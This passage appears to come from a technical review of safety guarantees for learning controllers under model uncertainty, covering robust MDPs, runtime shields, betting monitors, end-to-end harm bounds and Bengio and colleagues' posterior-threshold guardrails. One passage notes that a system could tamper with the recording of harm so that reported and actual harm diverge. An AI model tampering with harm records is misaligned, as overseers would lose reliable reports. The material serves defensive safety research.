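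Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues proved a general hardness theorem in 2013. According to *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it applies to convex sets with flat sides that meet none of the usual rectangularity conditions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the theorem doesn't apply to sets that limit the overall size of the model's error, measured by an Lp norm, and gives a method for checking policies under those sets.

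Finding a good policy can be hard even when checking one is easy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this for a type of fixed adversary. It also shows that methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck at one that isn't the best. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers problems with several limits, such as separate limits on collisions and battery use, where deciding whether any policy meets all the limits in the worst case is NP-hard, even if the set of transition probabilities is rectangular.

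If the set is a finite list of, say, 20 models, the verifier can check a given policy with 20 nominal proofs. Finding one policy that works under all 20 can be harder, because the policy may have to learn which model is true. Suilen and colleagues report that, with no fixed limit on the number of models, deciding whether some policy is certain to reach a goal under every model is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and probably harder.

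The results are much better for rectangular sets with flat sides. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) study total reward with a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. They prove that a verifier can check a given policy in polynomial time by solving a single linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. For any fixed discount factor, it can also find the best policy in polynomial time.

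If the discount factor is part of the input, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists. Such a method would settle a long-standing question about parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph. For an ordinary MDP, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time whatever the discount factor.

### A shield that allows every safe policy

A proof for one fixed policy is of little use to a system that is still learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the robust recursion to build a shield, a program that restricts a learning agent's choices so that the probability of breaking a safety rule stays below p under every model in the set.

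The first step is to translate the safety rule into a small automaton that tracks the history and detects when the agent has broken the rule. In one test world, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so combining it with the 225-cell grid gives a model with 4,950 states. In some of these states, the agent has broken the rule.

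The shield then needs an upper bound u(s) on the worst-case harm from each state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from there. Any function u is a valid bound if it is 1 in all harmful states and one step of the robust recursion doesn't raise it anywhere.

At runtime, the shield keeps a budget that starts at p. Before each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and a new budget for each possible next state. Each new budget must be at least u in that state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected new budget, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no higher than the current one.

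In the loading dock example, suppose the harm values in the table are the values of u. If the current budget is 0.12, the robot may take the step, since the worst-case average of u is only 0.102. The spare 0.018 can be added to u in every next state, which gives budgets of 0.618 at the edge, 0.118 off course and 0.038 if steady. If the current budget is 0.10, taking the step with probability 1 would exceed it. But if waiting has a worst-case harm of 0.05, the robot may step with a probability of up to 0.96 and otherwise wait.

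The safety argument resembles the one for betting monitors. The budget is not expected to grow, whatever probabilities the adversary picks from the set. It equals 1 in every harmful state, so the probability of ever reaching such a state can't exceed the starting budget p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent which follows the shield always has an acceptable choice, and that every policy the shield accepts is safe under every model in the set. They also prove a converse. If u is the exact worst-case harm, then for every policy safe under every model in the set, the shield accepts a policy that earns the same reward. Their theorem allows the shield to use a simplified model, but the converse then requires that the simplified model's history determines the full history.

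If u is only approximate, the reward lost depends on its error and on the slack, which is the difference between p and the value of u at the start. For a total reward that always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B × error / (error + slack)

With a slack of 0.04, this is about 5 percent of B when the error is 0.001 and 40 percent when the error is 0.01. Accurate calculation therefore matters most when the safety limit is only just achievable.

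The converse holds relative to the set and to an adversary that can change over time. For the drone in an unknown wind, the shield would still guard against a headwind in both directions. The shield is optimal in that it forbids nothing beyond what the rectangular set requires.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated environments: two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman. They built the sets using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with 95 percent confidence that the whole set was correct. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another from estimated probabilities without intervals.

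The robust shields met the safety limit wherever they could be built. The shield based on plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. In the slippery version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

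These results fit the theorems but add little independent evidence of safety. Each evaluation covered 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 6 percent, which is above the 5 percent limit in one of the Pacman tasks. The experiments also depend on a simulator that can sample any state and action on demand. For the grid of 225 cells and five actions, taking 20,000 samples of each combination requires 22.5 million samples. If the simulator is inaccurate, the resulting shield is safe in the simulator but may not be safe in the real environment.

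The shield needs to model only what affects safety. In Pacman, the coins affect the reward but not the danger from the ghost. Leaving them out reduces the model to 4,624 states. The full game has up to 2²⁸ coin arrangements for every position of Pacman and the ghost.

### Splitting a large model into parts

Many systems have parts that behave partly independently. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) use this structure in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* to reduce both the data and the computation that a robust proof needs. In a factored MDP, a state lists the condition of every part, and the probability of a next state is the product of the probabilities for the separate parts.

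One example is a network of computers, each of which is more likely to fail if a neighbour has failed. A network of ten computers has 1,024 joint states. But if each computer's failure depends only on its own condition and one neighbour's, there are just 40 failure probabilities to learn for each action. Each step also provides an observation of all ten computers.

But multiplying uncertain probabilities makes the inner step of the recursion harder. Suppose two computers fail independently, the first with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The possible joint distributions don't form a convex set, so the greedy method can't handle them exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case always combines extreme distributions of the separate parts, here 0.2 or 0.6 with 0.1 or 0.3. The verifier could check every combination, but the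 number of combinations can grow very quickly with more parts and outcomes.

A faster method gives each joint outcome its own interval. The probability that both computers fail then lies between 0.02 and 0.18, and the probability that only the second fails lies between 0.04 and 0.24. These intervals allow a distribution in which both probabilities take their maximum values. The second computer would then fail with probability 0.42, above its limit of 0.3. Including impossible distributions like this one makes the bound too pessimistic.

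The third method, a McCormick relaxation, keeps p and q in the calculation and limits their product with four linear inequalities. One is that pq is at least 0.2q + 0.1p − 0.02, which holds because (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) can't be negative. The verifier can then solve the inner step as a linear program of moderate size. This method also admits some impossible distributions, but fewer.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the methods on seven problems, with every probability uncertain by 0.025 in either direction. The table shows four of the problems. The gap is the relative difference between a method's guaranteed value and the exact value.

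| Problem | States | Time, all combinations | Time and gap, separate intervals | Time and gap, McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 11,153 | 2,536 s | 6 s, 11% | 44 s, 0% |
| Drone | 262,144 | 2,126 s | 90 s, 10% | 191 s, 0% |
| Stock trading | 12,481 | 68 s | 16 s, 31% | 68 s, 0% |
| Chain | 100 | 778 s | 0.6 s, 36% | 8 s, 0% |

The McCormick method matched the exact result in all seven problems, to the precision reported. It was 58 times as fast as checking all combinations on the aircraft problem but no faster on stock trading.

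Factoring the model also greatly reduced the data needed. On the aircraft problem, a learner that ignored the structure needed a million simulated flights to reach a certain guarantee. The factored model needed 60,000 with McCormick relaxations and 100,000 with separate intervals.

Even with factoring, the recursion still visits every one of the many joint states. Factoring also assumes that the computers are independent. If a power cut can stop all ten at once, the true world may lie outside the factored set, however wide the intervals for the separate computers are.

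### What each architecture has to compute

Test-and-switch needs a safety proof for the nominal model, a monitor, and a safety proof for the fallback. Set-wide verification needs a proof that covers every model in the set, and the designer may want to repeat it as the set shrinks. If the designer uses a posterior over theories, as Bengio and colleagues propose, a program must also update each theory's weight and find the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

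| Task | Main calculation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal proof | A weighted sum for each state, action and step | Before deployment |
| Monitor | An update of the bets and the wealth | After every observation |
| Fallback proof | A robust check of one fixed policy | Before deployment |
| Robust proof with intervals | A sort and a weighted sum for each state, action and step | Before deployment, then as often as useful |
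| Robust proof with factored sets | A linear program for each state, action and step | Before deployment, then as often as useful |
| Posterior weights | A likelihood for each theory | After every observation |
| Most cautious theory | A harm calculation for each plausible theory | Before every decision |

With intervals, a robust proof doesn't need much more computation than a nominal one. Sorting 125 next states takes roughly 900 comparisons, while the weighted sum takes 125 multiplications, so a robust step might take several times as long as a nominal one. The computation increases sharply when the inner step needs a linear program, and again when the set isn't rectangular.

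The monitor's computing time per step hardly depends on the size of the model. Kurečka and colleagues timed their monitors on one core of a desktop processor. The slowest benchmark had only 273 states, but some had up to 125 possible next states. On that benchmark, the average time per step ranged from 0.02 milliseconds for the transition-wise monitor to 6.5 milliseconds for the mixture of linear monitors, which updates 300 bets at once. Their largest benchmark, with 18 million states, was faster. At 6.5 milliseconds per step, a monitor can process about 150 observations per second, which is enough for most robots but not for a motor controller that acts 1,000 times per second.

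The fallback also needs a robust proof, but usually for only one fixed policy. Suilen and Pérez's method searches for the best policy by solving one linear program for the whole model and one for each state and action, repeating them all until the policy stops improving. For a grid with 225 cells and five actions, each round takes 1,126 linear programs. Checking a fixed fallback takes only one, and its solution gives the worst-case value from every starting state. A similar calculation for the probability of harm would show which states are recoverable.

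The two architectures also have different deadlines. A monitor must keep up with the system, because any delay in the calculation delays the alarm. A robust proof can lag behind the data, because a bound that holds for every model in the old set still holds when new data rule some of them out. Until the new proof is ready, the only loss is that the system is more restricted than the smaller set requires.

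On the drone problem, a McCormick proof takes about three minutes, so repeating it after every observation would be impractical. If the designer repeats it only when the amount of data doubles, ten proofs take about half an hour. The program can also start each proof from the previous result. If one step of the recursion doesn't raise the function u under the old set of models, it won't under a smaller set either. Further steps can then only lower u, and the program can stop at any time with a valid bound.

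Computing the exact posterior becomes impractical as the list of theories grows. If each theory consists of 30 yes-or-no assumptions, there are about a billion theories, and exact Bayesian updating calculates a likelihood for each of them after every observation. Finding the most cautious theory then requires a harm calculation for each theory that is still plausible. If harm can occur many steps later, each of these calculations is a separate nominal proof.

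### When the calculation is only approximate

Approximation in a monitor doesn't affect its false-alarm level as long as every bet is fair, as in the mixture of Kurečka and colleagues. The monitor may just take longer to detect a wrong model.

A safety proof can overestimate harm and still be valid, but it must not underestimate it. The relaxations of Schnitzer and colleagues only add models to the set, so their bounds are valid even when loose. In both nominal and robust proofs, a program that runs the recursion upwards from zero and stops early may report too little harm. For a run of fixed length, the program has to complete all the steps, and for an unlimited run it needs an upper bound like the function u in the shield.

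Approximate posteriors tend to make the harm bound too low. When the list of theories is long, the usual approach is to sample them in proportion to their posterior weight. But the bound depends on the most cautious plausible theory, which may have very little weight. In the earlier example with a million theories, the threshold for keeping a theory was 10⁻⁸. A sampler would need about 100 million draws, on average, to find a theory of that weight once. If the true theory is among those it misses, the guarantee no longer applies.

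A designer can correct for a known error in the estimated weights by lowering the threshold. If the estimated weight of a theory is never less than a tenth of its real weight, a threshold ten times lower keeps the true theory in the set with the same probability as before. This makes the set larger, and the designer must prove that the estimates are that accurate.

The search for the most cautious theory has the same weakness. If it stops early, it returns the theory that predicts the most harm among those checked so far. That gives a lower bound on the worst case, but a safety proof needs an upper bound. Intervals and factored models avoid this problem because their structure lets the verifier bound infinitely many models at once. If a list of theories has no shared structure, the verifier has to check every one to be certain.

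## What end-to-end bound each architecture can support

An end-to-end bound limits the probability of harm over a whole run, including runs in which the model is wrong, the alarm comes late or the fallback fails. For set-wide verification, the designer gets such a bound by adding two numbers. Calculating a bound for test-and-switch also requires a set of models, and the analogous sum, ε + α, is not a valid bound.

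### Adding the coverage error to the worst case

Suppose a designer builds a credal set from earlier data and chooses a policy whose probability of harm is at most H under every model in the set. If the set contains the true world, the probability of harm in the run is at most H. If it doesn't, the probability could be anything up to 1, but this happens with probability at most β. So

P(harm) ≤ H + β

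This treats every run with a faulty set as harmful, which is pessimistic, but the proof gives no reason to assume anything better.

The argument needs more care if the set shrinks during the run. Whether the set loses the true world then depends on the same observations as the harm, so the designer can't treat the two separately. The budget in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solves this. If we track the budget only until the set first excludes the true world, its expected value doesn't grow, because at every step before then the shield guards against every world in the set, including the true one. The probability of harm before the exclusion is therefore at most the starting budget, H. The set excludes the true world with probability at most β, so the total probability of harm is again at most H + β.

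A limit on each action gives a much weaker bound for the whole run. If the posterior-threshold rule permits only actions whose worst plausible harm is at most c, the bound over T actions is Tc + δ. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 0.1 probability of harm on each action has a 0.93 probability of harm within 25 actions.

All of this holds only if the truth was among the candidates to begin with.

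### Why ε + α fails for test-and-switch

Test-and-switch also has two small numbers, ε and α, and their sum bounds the probability of harm if the nominal model is right. In that case, a controller that never switches causes harm with probability at most ε, and the monitored system behaves differently only after a false alarm, which has probability at most α. The probability of harm is therefore at most ε + α, however dangerous the fallback is. For the crossing robot, this is 0.049 + 0.01 = 0.059.

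But the nominal model is almost never exactly right, and in any other world ε and α describe a model that doesn't apply. The monitor with the cut cable has an α of 0, so ε + α is 0.049, but on a floor with a slip rate of 0.20, the probability of a collision in 1,000 crossings is 0.18.

A smaller α also makes the sum look better while making the robot less safe, because the monitor then requires more evidence before switching. A robot on a slippery floor therefore keeps crossing for longer.

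### The bound that does hold

An honest bound has to start from the worlds that the system may meet. The designer states a class of possible true models, calculates the total harm in each, and takes the largest:

P(harm) ≤ the maximum, over all models M in the class, of [P(harm before the switch | M) + P(first harm after the switch | M)]

The class includes the nominal model and models both close to and far from it. α isn't a term in the bound and matters only through the alarm threshold, which affects how long the system runs in each world before the switch.

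This proof covers the controller, monitor and fallback together, over a set of models. A verifier can treat the three as one policy by adding the monitor's wealth to the state, so that "ready with a wealth of 40" and "ready with a wealth of 0.3" become different states. The set of models can then be much wider than when verifying the controller alone. For the controller alone, a bound that covers every slip rate from 0 to 1 is useless, because the probability of a collision is 0.63 at a rate of 1. Adding the monitor makes runs with a very high slip rate end early.

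Satellite navigation already uses a bound of this kind. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazardous event as one in which the system counts as available, the position error exceeds a set limit, and no effective warning reaches the user within an allowed time. For a precision approach to an airport, the probability of this event must stay below a specified figure, so a small average position error isn't enough.

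To evaluate this probability without assuming how faults are distributed, engineers can search all the faults under consideration for the worst one, as *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* describes. The search takes more computation than ready-made formulas but can give a tighter bound. The worst fault is probably of intermediate size, since a very large fault would trigger the detector and a very small one would barely move the position.

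Navigation engineers also use estimated fault probabilities, which makes the bound less pessimistic. If good records showed that the robot's floor differs from the nominal one on at most a tenth of days, its designer could weight the harm on those days by 0.1. But Yan and colleagues warn that if the list omits a relevant fault, or the probabilities are wrong, engineers may do the calculation correctly and still learn little about the real operation.

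### Solving the crossing robot

The robot makes up to 1,000 crossings, its nominal slip rate is 0.05, and α is 0.01. To keep the calculation short, assume that

- the slip rate is the same throughout the run, and the crossings are independent,
- a slip causes a collision with probability exactly 0.001,
- the monitor sees every slip and places the best possible bet, as if it had the true slip rate,
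- the alarm comes exactly at the ideal detection time, log(1/α) divided by the growth rate,
- the fallback is harmless, because the robot finishes its crossing and then stays at the kerb.

The table gives the expected number of collisions, assuming the robot carries on after each one, so its figures are slightly higher than the probability of at least one collision.

| True slip rate | Ideal detection time | Crossings before the run ends | Expected collisions |
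|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (nominal) | None | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 0.06 | About 4,600 | 1,000 | 0.060 |
| 0.072 | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| 0.08 | About 570 | 570 | 0.046 |
| 0.15 | About 66 | 66 | 0.010 |

The most slippery floor in the table is the safest, because the robot stops almost at once. The worst floor has a slip rate of 0.072, at which the alarm would come just as the run ends. On this floor, the probability of at least one collision is just under 0.070, more than the 0.059 one would expect from ε + α.

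### The error just too small to detect

The same pattern appears for other run lengths and slip rates. Let p be the nominal slip rate and p + d the true one. For small d, the best bet has a growth rate of about d²/(2p(1 − p)), so

detection time ≈ 2p(1 − p) · log(1/α) / d²

If d is so small that this exceeds T, the length of the run, the robot makes all T crossings, and a larger d means more slips. If d is large enough for the alarm to come before T, the number of slips is p + d times the detection time, which falls as d grows. The worst case is where the two meet, with a detection time of exactly T:

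d ≈ √(2p(1 − p) · log(1/α) / T)

Multiplying by T gives the number of extra slips over the whole run:

extra slips ≈ √(2p(1 − p) · T · log(1/α))

For the robot this is about 21, on top of the 50 slips that the nominal model predicts. The exact growth rate gives 22.

The excess grows with the square root of the run length. In a run of 100,000 crossings, the nominal model predicts 5,000 slips and the worst undetected floor adds about 210. That is ten times as many extra slips as before, but 4 percent of the nominal number instead of more than 40 percent. Tightening the false-alarm limit to α = 0.0001 raises the worst slip rate only slightly, from 0.072 to 0.082.

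A better monitor couldn't remove this excess. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests, if we test the nominal slip rate against 0.06 with a given false-alarm probability α, no test detects the higher rate more often than counting slips does. With 1,000 crossings and α at 0.01, counting slips raises an alarm in fewer than one run in five when the true rate is 0.06. Any monitor with the same α therefore lets at least four robots in five complete the run on such a floor.

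### Removing the idealisations

Real alarm times are random. On the worst floor, more than half of the robots would raise the alarm before the run ends, and the slower ones do no extra harm because the run is over by then. Averaging over the alarm times lowers the highest expected number of collisions to a little over 0.06, at a slip rate near 0.065. But this is for a monitor that is given the true slip rate. A monitor that starts with equal weight on all slip rates must gain about 3.8 more in log-wealth to make up for what it loses while learning. The worst slip rate is then about 0.081, again calculated from the ideal detection time.

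A larger problem arises when the slip rate isn't constant. Suppose the monitor always bets on a rate of 0.12. If the floor has that rate from the start, the alarm comes after about 122 crossings. If the floor is normal for 500 crossings and then somebody waxes it, the monitor typically loses 14.5 in log-wealth over those crossings and gains 18.9 over the next 500. It ends at 4.4, just below the 4.6 it needs to raise an alarm. The expected number of collisions is 0.085, which is worse than for any floor in the table.

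The designer can deal with changing floors by choosing the bet to suit the end-to-end bound. Suppose the monitor always bets on a slip rate of 0.0722, the rate just too small to detect. Each slip then adds 0.367 to its log-wealth, and each clean crossing subtracts 0.0236. No matter how the slips are spread over the 1,000 crossings, the log-wealth exceeds 4.6 by the 73rd slip at the latest. The robot therefore slips at most 73 times before it stops, and the probability of a collision is at most 0.073.

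This bound holds without assuming an ideal detection time, a constant slip rate or independent crossings. By Ville's inequality, the monitor's false-alarm level is still 0.01. The bet on 0.10 from the earlier examples would allow 79 slips. A plain counter that stops the robot at its 68th slip would do slightly better than either monitor, also with a false-alarm probability below 1 percent. However, the counter's threshold is right only for a run of 1,000 crossings.

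The remaining assumptions are harder to remove. If the fallback causes harm with probability up to f in some world, the designer has to add f to the bound. The assumed collision probability of 0.001 per slip matters even more. If it were as high as 0.01, the same 73 slips would allow a collision probability of 0.52. The slip monitor gives such a strong bound only because the events it uses as evidence are the same ones that endanger the robot.

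### The same robot under set-wide verification

For comparison, suppose a designer has watched 1,000 earlier crossings, of which 50 ended in slips. A Chernoff bound, which limits how often a count strays far from its expected value, shows that a floor with a slip rate u above 0.05 produces so few slips with probability at most

exp(−1,000 · D(0.05, u))

where D(0.05, u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between slip rates of 0.05 and u. This equals 0.01 when u is about 0.074. The credal set therefore contains all slip rates up to 0.074, with a coverage error of 0.01. At the highest rate, the next 1,000 crossings bring 0.074 expected collisions, so the end-to-end bound is 0.074 + 0.01 = 0.084.

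The upper limit of 0.074 is the highest slip rate that 1,000 past crossings can't rule out. It is close to the just undetectable rate of 0.072, the highest that 1,000 future crossings can't reveal, because the two calculations differ only in the order of the two rates in the divergence.

The set-wide designer can improve the bound somewhat. Using an exact binomial calculation instead of the Chernoff bound lowers the upper limit to about 0.068 and the total to 0.078. Reducing β to 0.001 makes the set larger and raises the Chernoff limit to 0.080, but the total still falls to 0.081. More data helps most. With 100,000 earlier crossings, the same proportion of slips and a β of 0.001, the bound is 0.054. Test-and-switch can't use earlier crossings in this way unless the designer also uses them to narrow the class of possible worlds.

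The bounds are similar in size but cover different worlds. The set-wide bound assumes that the slip rate stays within the set during the run. If somebody waxes the floor after data collection and the rate rises to 0.15, the expected number of collisions is 0.15, nearly twice the bound. With a fixed set, the robot gets no warning of this change, whereas the monitored robot stops after at most 73 slips.

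### Inference after a specification test

Statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades. A researcher tests whether a simple model fits the data and, if the test doesn't reject it, proceeds as though the model were true. Copas and Eguchi note that this habit tacitly assumes that an acceptable fit makes the resulting inferences sound.

Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call inference that ignores the selection step invalid. They also reject the common belief that this step has no effect in large samples if the selection method is consistent, meaning that it picks the right model with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. This belief can fail for the robot because, although any fixed error in the slip rate is detectable in a long enough run, for every run length there is a smaller error that is just too small to detect.

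*The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size of a Hypothesis Test* (Guggenberger, 2010) works out how bad the result can be in one common procedure. A researcher wants to test a claim about the effect of one variable on another. Ordinary least squares is valid only if the first variable is uncorrelated with the unobserved influences on the second. Two-stage least squares doesn't need this assumption but is less precise. The researcher tests the assumption and, unless the test rejects it, uses ordinary least squares.

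The final test is supposed to reject a true claim at most, say, 5 percent of the time. Guggenberger shows that in large samples its worst-case error rate is 100 percent for realistic ranges of the unknown correlation. The first test often misses small correlations that are still large enough to make the precise method unreliable. Guggenberger recommends skipping the first test and always using the robust method.

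In *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023), Armstrong, Kline and Sun look for something between the two. One of their examples is the effect of newspapers on voter turnout. The precise estimate is that an additional newspaper raises turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09, but it may be biased. The robust estimate is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. The usual rule is to use the precise estimate unless the two differ significantly, and here they don't.

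Armstrong and colleagues compare the average squared error of this rule with that of an oracle given the size of the bias. The rule does well when the bias is close to zero, but when the bias is about as large as the smallest difference the test can detect, the rule's error is 118 percent above the oracle's and 75 percent above the robust estimate's. This is the statistical counterpart of the floor with a slip rate of 0.072.

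Armstrong and colleagues' adaptive estimator blends the two estimates, with weights that change smoothly as the difference between them grows. Its error is at most 44 percent above the oracle's, and no other estimator has a lower maximum percentage above the oracle. A simpler rule has an error at most 46 percent above the oracle's. When the estimates are far enough apart, it moves the robust estimate towards the precise one by a fixed amount, which gives about 0.36 in the example. Armstrong and colleagues also study estimators that are optimal as long as the bias stays below an assumed limit. As the bias increases beyond that limit, their error grows without bound, much as a safety proof for a set of world models fails when the true model is outside the set.

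These results apply to control only by analogy. A researcher can average two estimates, but a car approaching a junction must either brake or drive on. Squared error also grows gradually with the size of a mistake, while a collision may be irreversible. But in control too, a test followed by a switch performs worst when errors are moderate, and a proof for the nominal model alone can't show this.

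### A switching algorithm with a proof for both worlds

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) is a closer parallel because its algorithm acts while it tests. A player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, whose payouts come from fixed distributions in the stochastic world and can follow any pattern in the adversarial world. The player's regret is how much less they earn than they would have by always playing the single best machine.

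The two-machine version of the algorithm starts by assuming the stochastic world. It tries both machines at random until one looks clearly better, then plays that one and occasionally samples the other. After every round, it checks whether the payouts are still consistent with fixed distributions. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a method designed for the adversarial world.

Bubeck and Slivkins prove a regret bound for each world. Over n rounds, regret is at most of order √n in the adversarial world, up to logarithmic factors, and grows only as a power of log n in the stochastic world. A standard stochastic method without the checks can have regret proportional to n in the adversarial world. Bubeck and Slivkins designed the checks to limit how much an adversary can make the player lose without a check failing. The sum ε + α doesn't account for this loss. They call the result a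 theoretical proof of concept.

According to a later paper, *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (2022), algorithms that start with the stochastic assumption and then abandon it have a regret bound that is worse by a logarithmic factor in the adversarial world, and the best methods for the standard problem don't try to identify which world they are in. For some tasks, no method is optimal in both worlds. *Best of both worlds* (2026) shows this for a player who only has to name the best machine at the end. Regret is also milder than physical harm, since a bad round adds a limited loss and the player can continue.

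### Errors that leave the observations unchanged

Some model errors don't affect what the system observes. Suppose the robot's bumper is too high to detect contact with a small dog. In the nominal model such contacts never happen, while in a second model they happen on one crossing in 100. Both models predict the same slips and the same bumper readings.

The observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so the probability of an alarm is at most α in the second world too. There, α also limits the chance that an alarm prevents a hit. Over 1,000 crossings in the second world, the robot is almost certain to hit a dog, and even with the best monitor the probability of a hit before any alarm is at least about 0.99. A score-based monitor can also miss a wind because errors in two directions cancel, but a better monitor could detect the wind using the same sensor, while detecting the dog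 would require a different one.

Set-wide verification covers the second model only if the designer has included it in the set. The worst-case probability of harm is then close to 1, so the robot stays at the kerb, and no number of crossings can remove the model from the set. If the designer has instead built the set from intervals around the observed slip rate, the second model is left out, because no model in that set has a state for contact with a dog. The verifier then reports a bound of 0.084, although the true probability of harm is close to 1.

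The earlier theories about actual and reported harm also fit the same observations, but only until the recording first fails. After that, the data match the theory about reported harm, and the true theory's weight is likely to fall, perhaps dramatically. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the system avoid the first instance of tampering, which it can do if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

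### Bounds for environments drawn from a distribution

The bounds so far hold for every world in a class. A designer who can sample many real environments may prefer a bound that holds for most of them. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), Schnitzer, Abate and Parker consider a drone that flies in different weather every day. They assume that each day's environment is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution.

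Suppose the robot's designer visits 300 randomly chosen floors and measures each slip rate exactly. If more than 1.5 percent of all floors had slip rates above some value, the chance that all 300 visits missed those floors would be at most about 1 percent. So the designer can be about 99 percent confident that at most 1.5 percent of floors are slipperier than the slipperiest one visited.

In practice, the designer can only estimate the slip rate on each floor, which adds a second layer of uncertainty. Schnitzer and colleagues learn an interval MDP for each sampled environment and calculate the policy's worst-case performance in it. Each value is a valid lower limit with high probability, but across hundreds of environments a few may be wrong. Their theorem allows for a few invalid limits and slightly raises the share of environments that may fall below the guarantee.

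Policies trained on one set of environments were checked on up to 300 others. In the drone task, the policy's guaranteed probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle was 0.710, compared with a true value of 0.711 in the worst sampled environment. With 99 percent confidence, at most 2.7 percent of new environments would fall below the guarantee, and the measured share was 0.3 percent. Leaving out the worst few samples gives a higher guarantee that covers fewer environments. Leaving out ten raised the limit on the share of new environments that would fall below the guarantee from 2.7 to 7.5 percent.

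The drone fails with probability at most 0.290 on a day the guarantee covers, and at most 2.7 percent of days are not covered. Adding these gives an end-to-end bound of 0.317 for a new day, or 0.327 including the 1 percent chance that the samples were misleading.

This sum resembles H + β, but the 2.7 percent refers to days, not to errors in the data. On an exceptionally windy day, every flight may have a risk much higher than 0.317. The bound is an average over days, so it suits an operator with a large fleet better than a passenger who has to fly in a storm. The bound also stops applying if the climate changes or the operator moves to another region, because the new days come from a different distribution.

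The theorem holds for any policy fixed in advance, so a designer could apply it to a controller, monitor and fallback together. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the interval calculation becomes overly conservative for policies with memory, and a monitor needs memory. But their method can also use performance limits estimated directly from test runs. The robot's designer could run the complete system many times on each of 300 floors and get a bound for most floors without specifying how the nominal model might be wrong.

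## How much useful behaviour each architecture gives up

A robot that never leaves the kerb has zero probability of collision, so a low bound on harm is of little use unless the robot also does its work. Conservatism here means the useful behaviour a design gives up, either because nobody could show that the behaviour was safe or because the fallback was running.

Set-wide verification gives up useful behaviour from the first step if its set is wide, and gives up more if a rectangular set contains worlds that nobody considers plausible. Test-and-switch gives up nothing until the monitor raises an alarm. It then loses useful behaviour if the alarm is false or if the model error it detected was harmless, and the loss lasts for the rest of the run if the system never switches back from its fallback.

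### Caution from the first step

Suppose the crossing robot's operator wants the probability of a collision to stay below 0.05 over the whole run. If the operator knew the slip rate was 0.05, the robot could make 1,000 crossings. A set-wide designer must assume the highest plausible slip rate, u, and choose the number of crossings, N, so that N × u × 0.001 + β is at most 0.05. The table uses the same Chernoff bound as before and shows the result if β is 0.001 and 5 percent of the earlier crossings ended in slips.

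| Earlier crossings | Highest plausible slip rate | Crossings permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.128 | about 380 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | about 610 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | about 930 |

With only 200 earlier crossings, the robot gives up about 620 crossings on a perfectly normal floor.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured this kind of loss in an early test of their posterior-threshold set. An agent chooses among 10 arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has 10 visible features that are randomly on or off. A hidden random list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's expected reward is the number of its active features that count, and the actual reward varies around this with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is one theory. The agent starts with equal weight on all of them and updates the weights after every reward.

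The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds about 4.1, which is the expected reward of the best arm, averaged over many random bandits. Pulling an arm with an expected reward of 2 causes an explosion with probability 0.02, and pulling one with an expected reward of 4 does so with probability 0.46. Bengio and colleagues chose this conflict between reward and safety on purpose.

The experiment compared four guardrails. Each one rejects an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a limit C, and the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

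- The posterior-threshold guardrail uses the highest probability given by any theory that stays in the set at threshold α.
- The product guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and explosion probability. Its proof assumes independent observations, which this agent's data are not.
- The averaging guardrail uses the posterior average.
- The cheating guardrail uses the true theory.

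Over 10,000 episodes, the posterior-threshold guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, so explosions were rare, but rewards were too, even with a more permissive C. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 the trend began to reverse because early explosions cut so many episodes short. At intermediate values of α, the results resembled those of the averaging guardrail.

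A calculation for the first step explains the two extremes. All theories have equal weight at that step, so the rule keeps about 1/α of them, which is two theories if α is 0.5 and all 1,024 if α is below 0.00098. If it keeps them all, every arm has a theory under which all its active features add reward. With C at 0.1, the rule then accepts only arms with at most two active features, and in 57 percent of episodes none of the ten arms has so few. The averaging guardrail accepts arms with up to four active features, so it rejects every arm in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. But an arm with four active features explodes with probability 0.46 if all four add reward.

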